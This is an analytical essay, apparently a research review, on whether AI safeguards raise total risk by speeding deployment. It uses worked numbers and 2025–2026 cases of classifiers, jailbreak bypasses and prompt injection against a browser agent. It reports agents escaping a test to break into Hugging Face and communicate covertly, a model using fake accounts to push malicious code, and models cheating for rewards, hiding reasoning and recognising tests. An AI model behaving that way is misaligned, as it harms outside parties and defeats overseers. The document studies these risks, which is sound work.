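The remaining reply, holism, concerns more than the first failure. In one version, people learn from a serious failure and prevent later ones. Cappelen and colleagues respond that if safety makes a single climb worse, it makes each later climb worse too, and that institutions may learn too slowly to keep up with AI. In another, the good AI does before the disaster outweighs the disaster. They consider this too speculative to rely on, since a system that could cure cancer could also create a horrific virus.

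The third version of holism uses the example of a terrorist who plans to attack a village of 2,000 people, a town of 30,000 and a city of 400,000. You can save only the village. If you do, the first attack falls on the town and is 15 times deadlier, but 2,000 more people survive, so you clearly should. Cappelen and colleagues agree, but doubt that AI is like this. With AI, the later disasters may not be certain, and an early disaster might lead people to protect themselves against later ones. Safety could also bring the final disaster closer, if AI that seems safe attracts more funding and so develops faster.

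### Testing the argument with numbers

Suppose an AI system gains power one level at a time. At each level, it has a 50% chance of failing without a safeguard and a 10% chance with one. In the first three rows of the table, the system stops gaining power after its first failure.

| Assumptions | Expected damage without the safeguard | Expected damage with the safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| The climb never ends; damage equals the level | 2 | 10 |
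| The climb stops at level 5; damage equals the level | 1.78 | 1.14 |
| The climb stops at level 5; damage is the level cubed | 13.8 | 15.9 |
| The same, but the climb continues after a failure | 112.5 | 22.5 |

If the level rises without limit, the system is certain to fail. The safeguard raises the expected level at first failure from 2 to 10, as the argument implies.

If the climb stops at level 5, the system may never fail. The safeguard lowers its chance of failing on the way from 97% to 41%. Failures occur at a higher level on average with the safeguard (2.8 instead of 1.8), but they are so much less likely that expected damage falls. If damage equals the level at which the system fails, the safeguard reduces expected damage in climbs of up to seven levels and increases it in longer ones.

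If damage grows with the cube of the level, a failure at level 5 is 125 times as bad as one at level 1. The safeguarded system is about twice as likely to fail at level 5 (6.6% against 3.1%), simply because it is much more likely to reach that level. This is enough to raise expected damage from 13.8 without safeguards to 15.9 with them.

A better safeguard would reverse this. At a failure chance of about 8% per level, expected damage is the same as with no safeguard, and at 1% it is only 2.2. As in the dangerous valley, a partial safeguard can be worse than none. One that cuts the failure chance from 50% to 25% is close to the worst possible, with expected damage of 22.2.

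Cappelen and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that there may be a maximum amount of damage, in which case their argument applies only up to that point. But even with a maximum, the safeguard can increase expected damage. If damage equals the level up to a maximum of 5, and the level never stops climbing, the safeguard raises expected damage from 1.94 to 4.10. It would help if the level stopped climbing while the system was still safe.

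Developers might stop because they run out of money or computing power, or because a government makes them. Another commenter on the forum page objected that Cappelen and colleagues had missed a pause, the central safety measure that people worried about extinction propose. A pause takes the climber off the cliff, so the third premise doesn't hold for it. However, the table slightly overstates the benefit of stopping, because it assumes that a system that reaches level 5 safely does no damage afterwards. People would presumably keep using the system, and it could still fail.

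Counting benefits can also change the answer. In the endless climb, the system safely passes an average of nine levels with the safeguard and one without it. If each safely passed level brings a benefit worth more than 1, the extra benefits outweigh the extra damage.

The last row of the table drops the assumption that failure stops the developer. A fall ends a climb, but a company whose AI system fails may repair it and carry on. If the company continues to level 5 whatever happens, the safeguard cuts total damage by four fifths, however steeply damage grows with power. As in the village example, the first disaster is bigger but the total damage is smaller. The climbing argument therefore works only if early failures stop developers, or at least slow them down considerably.

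### Visible problems and hidden ones

Wei Dai, a computer engineer, makes a related argument in *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems* (2025). Dai calls a safety problem legible if company leaders and policymakers can readily understand it, and are therefore unlikely to allow a system's deployment until someone has solved it. An illegible problem is hard to understand or easy to overlook, so they may well allow deployment while it remains unsolved. Dai argues that solving highly legible problems does little to prevent an existential catastrophe and may even make one more likely, because it brings deployment forward and leaves less time to solve the illegible ones. Dai considers making an illegible problem legible almost as good as solving it.

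Suppose a model has a visible fault with a 30% chance of causing a disaster and a hidden fault with a 10% chance. If the company won't release the model until it has fixed the visible fault, the fix raises the risk from zero to 10%, because the company then releases the model with the hidden fault still in it. If the company would have released the model anyway, the fix lowers the risk from 37% to 10%.

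Much of the discussion under the post was about which of these companies is more realistic. One commenter doubted what they called the "halt assumption", that leaders will stop when they can see an unsolved problem. They pointed out that the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with Elon Musk's company xAI about a week after its chatbot Grok had called itself "MechaHitler". Another expected competitive pressure to make companies deploy a system even if someone had clearly shown a 20% chance of catastrophe. Dai answered that the argument still applies to whichever problems hold up deployment. That is logically correct, but there may be few such problems.

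When asked for examples, Dai suggested that most AI companies wouldn't release a model that openly wished for human extinction or helped terrorists build bioweapons on demand. Illegible problems are harder to illustrate, because most people wouldn't accept a good example as a real problem. Dai's follow-up post, *Problems I've Tried to Legibilize*, lists several, including AI systems that are bad at philosophy but help with safety research, and the human tendency to neglect risks while trying to do good.

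Other readers accepted the concern but gave different reasons for it. One thought that work on legible problems often makes hidden ones worse, with reinforcement learning from human feedback as the main example. Training a model to please human raters might, for instance, teach it to hide faults they would dislike. If so, a safeguard could do harm even if it gave nobody false confidence. The same reader was suspicious of any argument that an improvement is harmful because other people will respond badly to it. Dai replied that research into more powerful AI also does harm partly through other people's decisions, such as deploying a system too soon or failing to secure it.

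Dai's post also mentions a counterargument from Paul Christiano, who helped develop this kind of training. People may have to solve visible problems in current models to learn how to solve hidden problems in later ones. Whether a problem is visible also depends on who is looking. A chief executive may not understand a flaw that is obvious to safety researchers, so researchers who appear to be working on visible problems may believe they are working on hidden ones.

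The argument could itself do harm. One reader said it made them care slightly less about protecting against chemical, biological and nuclear threats from AI. That would do more harm than good if companies are going to release their models either way.

A levee that stops frequent small floods but not rare large ones has the same structure. Suppose small floods come once in ten years and cost 10 units each, while large floods come once in 200 years and cost 1,000. Expected damage is 1 unit a year from small floods and 5 from large ones. The levee stops nearly all the floods that people remember, but it reduces total expected damage only from 6 units a year to 5. If building behind the levee then grows by 20%, expected damage returns to 6.

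The AI equivalent would be a safeguard that stops the failures users complain about but does little to prevent potentially catastrophic ones. Break-even growth would then be far lower than the fall in complaints suggests. Hydrologists can estimate the size of a rare flood from past records, but there is no record of AI catastrophes from which to estimate the remaining danger.

### Small failures as warnings

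If small failures make people more careful, a safeguard that prevents them leaves people less careful than they would have been. Guest and colleagues illustrate this with the chatbot that Microsoft added to its Bing search engine in early 2023. The chatbot, also known as Sydney, alarmed people by producing threats and declarations of love. They think Microsoft could have used existing methods, particularly reinforcement learning from human feedback, to make it less blatantly misaligned, but they suggest that Microsoft's failure to do so may have been good for the world. Those methods wouldn't necessarily have worked on more capable systems, so a well-behaved Sydney might have created a false sense of security. The actual Sydney made many people aware of the alignment problem without doing much harm.

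A small failure that does 1 unit of harm is worth having if it cuts the chance of a 1,000-unit disaster by more than 0.1 percentage points, but one that does 100 units of harm has to cut it by more than 10 percentage points. Guest and colleagues show that Sydney did little harm, but not that the attention it received made any later system safer.

According to Sterri and Skjelbred's summary, *AI Survival Stories* (Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, 2025) argues that preventing accidents may raise the risk of extinction by making the public complacent and a ban on dangerous AI research less likely. On this view, it might be better to let some accidents happen and use them to win support for a ban.

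Sterri and Skjelbred (2025) object in a published reply, *Automation and Its Discontents*, that it is probably wrong to make serious accidents more likely for the sake of a ban that may never come and may not be necessary. They also doubt that the strategy would work. Companies can present a small accident as a technical glitch they have since fixed, while a huge one may come too late for anyone to respond. A dangerous system might also behave well until it is too powerful to control, in which case there would be no warning. Finally, people who did nothing to prevent an accident will struggle to use it as an argument for safety. Sterri and Skjelbred don't reject using harm to build support, but they would rather use public anger over jobs lost to automation, which they consider harder to dismiss as a glitch.

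People often fail to act even on enormous harm. *Warning Shots for AI Existential Risk* (2026) points out that Covid-19 caused between 15 and 35 million extra deaths, yet societies have done surprisingly little to prepare for another pandemic. The paper argues that an effective warning has to be sudden and unexpected, that people have to blame AI for it, and that it has to turn them against further AI development. A series of gradually worsening incidents may not be sudden enough, because people get used to each one. An AI-assisted cyberattack may not turn people against AI development, because the obvious response is to build better AI for defence. *Will there be warning shots?*, from If Anyone Builds It, makes a similar point about an AI-assisted bioweapon, after which companies might ask for permission to rush ahead with AI that can defend against pandemics.

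Theoretical models differ on whether a warning would slow a race. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models a race in which a disaster harms the leader and the follower equally, so learning that the disaster would be worse than expected barely changes the advantage of being first. If each developer thinks its own system is safer than its rival's, a warning even speeds up the race. In this model, a warning helps only if it leads to something that changes the payoffs, such as liability for harm. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, by contrast, firms can sustain a safe pace only if the danger is high enough, so a warning that raised their estimate of the danger could bring them back to that pace.

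### Warnings in 2025 and 2026

*What Makes a Warning Shot?* (2026), a commentary on AI policy, lists recent incidents that might have served as warnings but mostly didn't. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a Chinese state hacking group had used Claude to automate 80–90% of the work in several successful operations. Congress held a hearing that also covered quantum and cloud computing, and interest soon faded. Over the following three months, an attacker used Claude and ChatGPT to break into nine Mexican government agencies and stole hundreds of millions of records. This drew even less reaction. In April 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its model Claude Mythos Preview had broken out of a test environment and posted on public web pages.

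The incident that did change developers' conduct came in July. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), AI agents taking an internal hacking test with reduced safeguards got onto the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, while looking for answers to the test. In late May, an OpenAI team had already seen agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission. When the agents' activity caused an outage in early July, the people who dealt with it didn't understand what these earlier warning signs meant. They closed the security holes they knew about, incidentally erasing the agents' messages, and the company restarted its tests. Within days, the agents had found another way to communicate.

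This is close to what Dai fears, on a small scale. OpenAI fixed the visible problem, took the fix as a reason to continue, and left the underlying problem in place. The first failure did little harm and provided useful information, but the company learned little from it until a larger failure followed.

OpenAI called the Hugging Face incident a "warning shot" and tightened its controls. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, reports that OpenAI also paused some training for two weeks and introduced monitoring that alerts staff within 30 minutes and stops the model if they can't resolve the alert in that time. Anthropic paused training of unreleased models for several weeks after incidents of its own, and cut off most outbound internet traffic from its computing clusters. It also moved about 150 product engineers to security work, but that move began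 in April, so the July incidents can't have been the original reason. More than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter asking the US government to help build a way to slow AI development if necessary, and OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter.

Critics doubted that the pauses would change much. In Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has already blown past its own internal red lines* (2026), experts said that OpenAI's own policy may already have required a pause. Gizmodo's *Anthropic says it hit the brakes on AI testing following autonomous hacks* accused OpenAI and Anthropic of mostly paying lip service to global rules while continuing development. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Nolan that the pauses were a good first step but that the industry needed predictable slowdowns that outsiders could verify.

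According to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026), OpenAI paused some work on its next model, Astra, but still intended to release it. The July incident therefore led to better monitoring and temporary pauses, but neither OpenAI nor Anthropic gave up building more powerful models. This outcome is closer to the last row of the table, in which failures don't end the climb and safeguards reduce total damage, than to the climber's fall.

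It is less clear why this incident had an effect when the others didn't. *What Makes a Warning Shot?* suggests that presentation was a large part of the reason, because the companies themselves told the public that the incident mattered. The escape in April was similar in kind, but Anthropic described it deep inside a 244-page document. If so, developers could get more warning from the failures they already have by reporting them prominently, without leaving any model less safe than they could make it.

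## Classifiers and the release of more capable models

Anthropic's release of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 tests three of the five premises: that the safeguard lowers the risk per use, that perceived risk was holding deployment back, and that deployment then grows. Anthropic stated its condition for a wide release two months in advance, built classifiers to meet that condition, and then released the model. Its AI agent for web browsers grew from 1,000 users to about 21 million while the attack rates Anthropic measured fell. These figures allow a rough comparison between the agent's growth and break-even growth.

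### From Mythos Preview to Fable 5

In April 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to a small group of cyber defenders and companies that maintain critical software, through a programme called Project Glasswing. Anthropic said it hoped to offer models of this class to all its users once it had safeguards that could reliably prevent misuse. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use*, the company had believed that no existing safeguards were sufficient. SC Media, a cybersecurity news site, reports that Anthropic had announced 150 more Glasswing members about a week before the public release.

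On June 9 Anthropic released a successor in two versions. It gave the Glasswing partners Claude Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, and released Claude Fable 5, the same model with stronger classifiers, to everyone. Both cost $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens (a token is a short piece of text, often a word or part of one), less than half the price of Mythos Preview but twice that of Opus 4.8, Anthropic's next most capable model.

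Fable 5's classifiers screen for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and for attempts at distillation, which means copying a model's abilities by training another model on its answers. According to SC Media, the cybersecurity safeguards work in two stages. The first checks the model's internal activity for signs of misuse, and the second makes the final decision on anything the first flags. When a classifier blocks a request, Opus 4.8 answers instead and the user sees a notice. In early data, this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions.

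Someone who triggers a classifier therefore gets only the help that an older, publicly available model would give. The added danger comes from jailbreaks and from harmful requests that the classifiers miss.

The test results Anthropic published were good. When nobody tried to evade the classifiers, Fable 5 made no progress on a set of hacking tasks. One outside partner sent it single harmful requests using 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques, and it complied with none of them. A bug bounty, in which outsiders look for weaknesses, produced no universal jailbreak in more than 1,000 hours. However, the UK government's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief initial test.

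These results support the first premise if the comparison is with the same model sold to the public without classifiers. They are weaker evidence about how Fable 5 compares with Glasswing, because the public includes people whom Glasswing would have turned away. Suppose that 1 in 10 million requests from vetted defenders is malicious, but 1 in 10,000 from the public. The classifiers must then stop 99.9% of malicious requests to bring the risk per request down to the level among vetted defenders. If the number of requests also grows, they must stop an even larger share to keep the total risk from rising.

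Anthropic's own statements support the third premise. In *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public*, Nolan (2026) quotes Dianne Na Penn, an Anthropic head of product management, as saying the timing of the release was "very much due to" greater confidence in the guardrails. The technology news site TechSpot also reports Anthropic's argument that only this level of caution could justify a wider release.

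A company would probably say this whatever its reasons, so its earlier conduct is better evidence. Anthropic did not sell the model to the general public for two months, which presumably lost it revenue. The amount is uncertain because Anthropic was also short of computing capacity, and a company that can't serve everyone loses less revenue by waiting. In June it expected very high demand for Fable 5 and planned to include it in subscription plans for only two weeks, then remove it until there was enough capacity to restore it.

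### The export controls of June 2026

On June 12, three days after the release, the US government placed export controls on both models. Researchers at Amazon had found a way to prompt Fable 5 that got past its safeguards. The model identified several software flaws and, in one case, wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. The order required Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using the models, inside or outside the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for all users.

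Anthropic then gave the same material to other models. Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, from a Chinese family of models with downloadable weights, could all identify the same flaws. Every model Anthropic tried, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its smallest, could write the same demonstration. On this evidence, the bypass gave an attacker nothing that was hard to get elsewhere. Anthropic had an obvious interest in reaching that conclusion, although it reviewed the evidence with Amazon and the government.

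The company trained a new classifier anyway. It blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, but it also stops harmless requests more often during routine coding. According to Anthropic, testers at the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation examined the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

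A perceived risk stopped all use of the model for 19 days, and use resumed once there was a better classifier. This time the government imposed the restraint. Even a developer that cared only about revenue would have had good reason to build the safeguard.

Perceived and actual risk are also easier to tell apart in this episode than in most. If Anthropic's comparison is right, the new classifier removed very little danger, since weaker models would have done the same work. Its main effect was to satisfy people who could keep the model off the market. Fable 5's return on July 1 brought back its benefits and any other risks it carried.

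Anthropic has since begun drafting a common scale for jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would score how much a jailbreak lets an attacker do beyond what existing tools allow, how many tasks it works for, how much effort an attack needs, and how easy the technique is to find. Anthropic had in effect applied the first criterion to Amazon's bypass when it gave the same material to weaker models.

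### Fewer blocks and lower prices

After the July change, Anthropic's updates mostly loosened the filters.

| Date in 2026 | Safeguards | Price and access |
|---|---|---|
| June 9, Fable 5 | Almost all biology requests and a wide range of cybersecurity requests go to a weaker model | Open to everyone at $10 and $50 per million tokens |
| July 1, Fable 5 returns | New cybersecurity classifier, with more false alarms | Open to everyone again |
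| August 7, biology update | About 85% fewer biology requests go to a weaker model | Everyday health and study questions allowed |
| September 1, Fable 5.1 | About 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per coding session | Typical cost about 25% lower; users may look for software flaws |
| November 9, Fable 5.2 | About 55% fewer blocks than Fable 5.1 (60% in cybersecurity, 40% in biology) | $8 and $40 per million tokens |

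If the percentages are comparable, the two cybersecurity reductions left about 16% as many interventions as in August (0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16), and the two biology reductions left about 9% as many as at launch. Both results are rough because Anthropic measured the reductions on different sets of products.

A better classifier can block less without letting more harm through, and much of the August change seems to have been this kind of improvement. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes how the company rewrote the rules the classifier learns from and retrained it. People could then ask Fable 5 to explain a lab result or a symptom. Questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to a weaker model, because the answers can help a weapons programme as well as a drug company.

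The September change in cybersecurity went further. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* attributes the reduction partly to a decision to let the model look for software flaws. Defenders need to find flaws before they can repair them, but attackers also start by looking for them. The classifiers still redirect requests to write exploits or do penetration testing, in which a tester tries to break into a system. But Anthropic had previously treated some of the requests that now get through as too ambiguous to allow, so risk per use may have gone up.

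Anthropic relaxed another safeguard at the same time. In June it had required all traffic on models of this class to be stored for 30 days, partly to detect attacks spread over many requests. In September it let eligible business customers use Fable 5.1 without this storage until a new system for keeping the data on the customer's own cloud was ready. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) presents the whole release as a response to customers' concerns.

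Such pressure is lopsided because programmers notice and complain when the classifier blocks a harmless request, but nobody complains when it lets a harmful one through. In this record, only the government's intervention pushed toward a stricter classifier.

*Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports Anthropic's statement that Fable 5.2's safeguards are as robust as Fable 5.1's. Risk per use could still have changed, because a filter can be just as hard to break and still cover fewer requests.

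The damage from a failure has probably increased. Mythos 5.2, the version of Fable 5.2 with fewer restrictions, rediscovered 89.6% of 1,829 known software flaws in an Anthropic test. An engineer at Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, told Anthropic that Mythos 5.2 roughly doubled the results of Mythos 5.1 there. The same ability helps Mozilla repair Firefox before anyone attacks it, which also lowers the damage from other models. In the formula R = N × p × L, lower prices and fewer blocks should have raised N. The model's greater skill raises L if someone gets past the classifiers, and the published figures don't show what happened to p.

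### A browser agent and hidden instructions

The second case, Claude in Chrome, has better data. This extension lets the model read web pages, click buttons and fill in forms, using accounts the user is already logged into. This exposes it to prompt injection, in which somebody hides instructions in a page or an email to make the agent act against its user. In one of Anthropic's early tests, a fake message from an employer got the agent to delete the user's emails.

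Anthropic linked access to safety at each stage of its Chrome extension's release. In August 2025, Anthropic's *Piloting Claude for Chrome* announced a trial with 1,000 subscribers and said access would grow as the company developed stronger safety measures. In November, Anthropic said better resistance to attacks had informed its decision to extend access to everyone on its Max plan, one of its more expensive subscriptions. The extension opened to all paid plans on December 18, according to Zenity Labs' *Claude in Chrome*. In August 2026, Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome is generally available* said the company's defences had given it the confidence to end the trial period.

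The user numbers after the pilot come from outside the company. Koi, a security firm, reported more than 3 million users in March 2026. Extension Auditor, a site that reviews browser extensions, lists 21 million for a version last updated in November.

| Stage | Successful attacks in Anthropic's tests | Older set-up on the same test | Users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot, August 2025 | 11.2% | 23.6% without the new defences | 1,000 |
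| All Max subscribers, November 2025 | 1.4% | 10.7% with the pilot's set-up | Not published |
| All paid plans, from December 2025 | No new figure at the opening | – | Over 3 million by March 2026 |
| General availability, August 2026 | 0–0.3%, depending on the model | 16.7% with the safeguards of November 2025 | 21 million by November 2026 |

The agent also gained more freedom. In the pilot, it normally asked before risky actions, such as buying something or sharing personal data, and could not use financial sites. According to a later Anthropic help page, it may enter them if the user agrees. By August 2026, the agent could act without asking each time if a classifier judged the action safe and consistent with the user's request. Anthropic says this is now the default in at least one version.

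This case therefore includes all the forms of growth in the fourth premise: more users, more sensitive uses and a more capable system. The programmer Simon Willison had thought the pilot itself premature, calling 11.2% "still a catastrophic failure rate", and found it hard to see how releasing such agents could be wise without complete protection.

### Comparing the browser figures with break-even growth

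Anthropic replaced its tests with harder ones as the models improved, so the first and last success rates aren't directly comparable. But each later test included an older set-up, so multiplying the reductions measured on each test gives a rough overall figure. On the November 2025 test, the success rate fell from 10.7% to 1.4%, a factor of 7.6. On the August 2026 test, it fell from 16.7% to 0.3% for Fable 5, a factor of 56. Multiplying the two gives a break-even growth of about 425.

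The number of users grew 21,000-fold, about 50 times more than that. Anthropic also reports a rate below 0.08% for Opus 4.8 against a combination of known attacks. If this is comparable with the November test, the rate has fallen at least 134-fold since the pilot, which leads to a similar conclusion.

For two of the models in the August test, Sonnet 5 and Opus 5, no attack succeeded once the safeguards were on. A true success rate of zero would cancel any amount of growth, but a test can't establish that the rate is zero. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that attacks failed in all 129 browser scenarios. If each scenario were an independent trial, an agent with a true failure rate of 2% would still pass all 129 about 7% of the time.

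The success rate would have to be far lower than 0.3% to keep the total number of successful attacks from rising. If every user met one hidden attack a year, the 1,000 pilot users would suffer 112 successful attacks at a rate of 11.2%. At 0.3%, 21 million users would suffer 63,000. To keep their total to 112, the rate would have to be about 1 in 190,000. How often people really meet such attacks is unknown, but the comparison holds as long as the frequency is the same for both groups.

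A popular product attracts more attackers, and an attacker with many users to target also gets many attempts. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that strong attacks by the security firm Gray Swan succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with a hundred. If the attempts had been independent, at least one in a hundred would have succeeded almost every time, so some defences held against repeated attempts. Still, the single-attempt rate greatly understates what a persistent attacker can achieve.

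Several things make the comparison look worse than it is. The 21 million may include people who installed the extension and rarely use it. Anthropic's testers try harder than most real attackers, and the company found that all the successful attacks in its August test were in low-severity scenarios. Most importantly, the baseline is a pilot limited to 1,000 people to keep exposure low, so almost any successful product would create more exposure.

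The pilot was also safer than 11.2% suggests. Anthropic tested the agent acting on its own, whereas most pilot users had to approve risky actions and could have stopped some attacks themselves. The real fall in risk per use was therefore smaller than the test results imply.

These rates don't cover flaws elsewhere in the software. Koi found one that let any website send the agent instructions as though the user had typed them. The defences against prompt injection train the model to distrust text from web pages, so they help little when the text seems to come from the user. Such a flaw would have put 1,000 people at risk during the pilot, but the agent had more than 3 million users when Koi reported it.

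### What would have happened without the safeguards

If Anthropic would never have released Fable 5 without classifiers, then all the harm and all the good that the public version does is due to the classifiers. But Anthropic says that the very broad biology classifier let it release the model while it worked on a more precise one, and that waiting for much better safeguards would have delayed general access "by weeks or months". On that account, the release would have come anyway, so the broad classifier added only the harm done in those weeks or months.

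Anthropic might also have released the model on the same date with weaker filters. If so, the classifiers reduced the harm. The company had commercial reasons to go ahead. Nolan notes that the release came just over a week after Anthropic confidentially filed to go public. Penn told TechSpot that the filtered version was "the best product choice" for users, which suggests the company was choosing how to release a product. But the two months of restricted access in the spring are evidence against the idea that it would have released the model in any condition.

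The June tests showed that weaker models, including a rival's and one with downloadable weights, could already do the narrow task in Amazon's report, so keeping Fable 5 off the market would not have protected anyone from that kind of use. But criminals could not simply have switched to an equivalent for the abilities that led Anthropic to restrict Mythos Preview. Anthropic considers Mythos 5 better at finding and exploiting flaws than any other model, and Axios reports that OpenAI also limits unrestricted access to its cyber-capable models to vetted researchers and partners.

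Public release can help others catch up, because a company needs access to Fable 5 to distil it. Anthropic says that distillers often use thousands of fake accounts. They could then release models with the copied abilities but without adequate safeguards. Anthropic's classifiers against distillation are meant to prevent this, and it strengthened its defences in September. If these defences fail, some of the harm from releasing Fable 5 will come from models that Anthropic does not control, and a count of misuse on its own servers won't include it.

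For browser agents, competition is a stronger reason to think that people would have been exposed anyway. When the pilot began, Anthropic called such agents inevitable and said others were already appearing. The AI browsers Comet, from Perplexity, and Atlas, from OpenAI, came out before Anthropic opened its agent to all paid plans. In the Gray Swan test that The Decoder describes, attack success rates against models such as Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1 were as high as 92%. A user who would otherwise have chosen one of those models may be safer with Claude, but someone who would have kept reading their own email is more exposed. How many of the 21 million belong to each group is unknown, and finding out matters more than measuring the attack rate more precisely.

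### Whether risk still holds developers back

Later reporting gives more reason to believe in "meaningful restraint" among AI developers, though the forum commenter who saw little of it had a reasonable case at the time. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on more than two dozen sources familiar with debates inside the two companies. It reports that both have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones and have struggled to make them safe enough to release. Many employees no longer believe this is possible. Some want to keep the most capable models for internal use, and others want to stop training new ones.

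The sources are anonymous, and employees' fears don't establish what executives will decide. Researchers told Mills that they expect executives to choose profit over safety. OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow releases. Anthropic said it might hold back even at a cost, and pointed to delays in training a recent model while it improved security. If these accounts are right, companies now have a good deal of unreleased capability, and a safeguard that people trusted could lead them to release it.

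Fable 5's classifiers stop outsiders from misusing a model, but the fears that Mills reports are mainly about control. Models cheat to win rewards during training, and the most advanced ones have hidden their reasoning or given misleading accounts of it. A better filter for hacking requests would do little about that, so it should not persuade a careful company to release such a model. A different kind of safeguard, one that seemed to show that the model was under control, might persuade the company, and would then release much more capability than Fable 5's classifiers did.

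Keeping a model inside the company does not eliminate its risk either, as Anthropic's spokesperson told Mills. Unreleased models caused the break-in at Hugging Face. A fair comparison therefore weighs the harm from public use against the harm the same model could do inside the company. If a safeguard also makes internal use safer, it reduces risk even before the model is released.

### Harm after release

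Anthropic's announcements about Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 cover tests, blocks and jailbreaks, but not how many people use the models, how many harmful requests got through or what damage followed. At the end of June, Anthropic considered every jailbreak of Fable 5 reported by then to be minor, and in September it had found no evidence of a critical one. This is only mildly reassuring, because a developer learns about jailbreaks from people who report them and from its own monitoring, and a criminal with an effective jailbreak has strong reason to keep it secret.

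The serious incidents in the previous section don't measure the effect of releasing Fable 5. The Chinese campaign and the Mexican thefts came before the model existed, and the Hugging Face break-in happened during an internal test. The first two show that people were already doing harm with older public models, so some misuse of Fable 5 may replace misuse that would have happened anyway.

In both cases, safeguards made wider deployment possible, as the developer said. For Fable 5, no published figure shows whether total risk rose or fell. The browser figures imply that the expected number of successful attacks is far higher than it was in the pilot, unless the true attack rate is now extremely small. They don't show that people suffer more attacks than they would have with rival agents, or that the losses exceed the value of the agent's work. Anthropic already collects new attacks from real-world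 monitoring to train its defences, so it may have part of the missing count of attacks.

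## Evaluations, audits and reliance on them

Unlike Fable 5's classifiers, which changed what users could get from the model, an evaluation or audit works only by changing what people believe. It therefore bears directly on the argument's second premise, that people perceive a fall in risk. A reassuring result misleads people only if their confidence rises more than the evidence justifies.

### How much a passed test should reassure

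Suppose 5% of new models have a dangerous fault. A company tests each model, withholds any that fail and releases the rest. A good test catches 80% of the faults, and a poor one catches 20%. Neither raises false alarms.

| Chance that the public gets a faulty model | No test | Good test | Poor test that the company thinks is good |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company would otherwise have withheld every model | 0% | 1% | 4% |
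| The company would otherwise have released every model | 5% | 1% | 4% |

The same test can raise or lower the risk, depending on what the company would have done without it. If the company would have withheld every model, testing allows a few faulty ones to be released. If it would have released every model, even a poor test that the company overrates lowers the risk a little.

Overconfidence matters most for companies whose accepted level of risk falls between the risks that remain after a pass on each test. Suppose a company will accept a 2% chance that a model is faulty. After a pass on the good test, the chance is about 1%, so the company releases the model. After a pass on the poor test, the chance is still about 4%, and a company that understood this would hold the model back.

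### The false sense of security

Guest and colleagues describe several ways safety work can lead decision-makers, or society as a whole, to think the risk of a large accident or serious misuse is low when it isn't.

A system may look safer than it is. For example, a robot that was supposed to grasp objects instead held its gripper between the camera and the object, so the people rating it thought it had succeeded. In 2023, it was still hypothetical that a model might deliberately behave well until its release. Evaluators now worry about evaluation awareness, in which a model recognises a test and may act differently because of it. In March 2026 METR, a nonprofit that assesses the capabilities and risks of AI models, reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 and warned that evaluation awareness might weaken the evidence that the model was well aligned (METR, 2026).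 Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes.

A test by the UK's AI Security Institute shows that good behaviour can be hard to interpret. The institute gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise with internet access switched on and the usual cyber safeguards switched off. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the exercise in nine of 43 runs, in ways that affected real people and organisations. It used fake accounts to press a real software developer to approve malicious code. Newer models behaved better, but XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the institute disagree about why. The danger has fallen if the improvement came from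 better training, but perhaps not if the newer models recognised the test.

This evaluation also caused some harm itself, so a test can do more than provide information. The institute has since stopped giving models internet access by default in its cyber tests.

A method may also work on today's systems but not on later ones. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) gives a precedent from aviation. Boeing told regulators that a new subsystem in the 737 MAX 8 had already performed well in a military tanker aircraft. That record may have been accurate, but the airliner's version differed in important ways, and nobody told the pilots. Fatal accidents followed, and regulators grounded the fleet for well over a year.

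AI researchers express similar reservations about their own methods. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, judges most current language models to be "pretty well aligned" but is very worried about future ones. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) describes using AI to review GPT-5's written reasoning for signs that it was underperforming on purpose. METR thought such underperformance unlikely, though the review did catch many cases of cheating. It expected that extending the approach to more capable models would take considerable work. METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that these capabilities were also becoming harder to measure.

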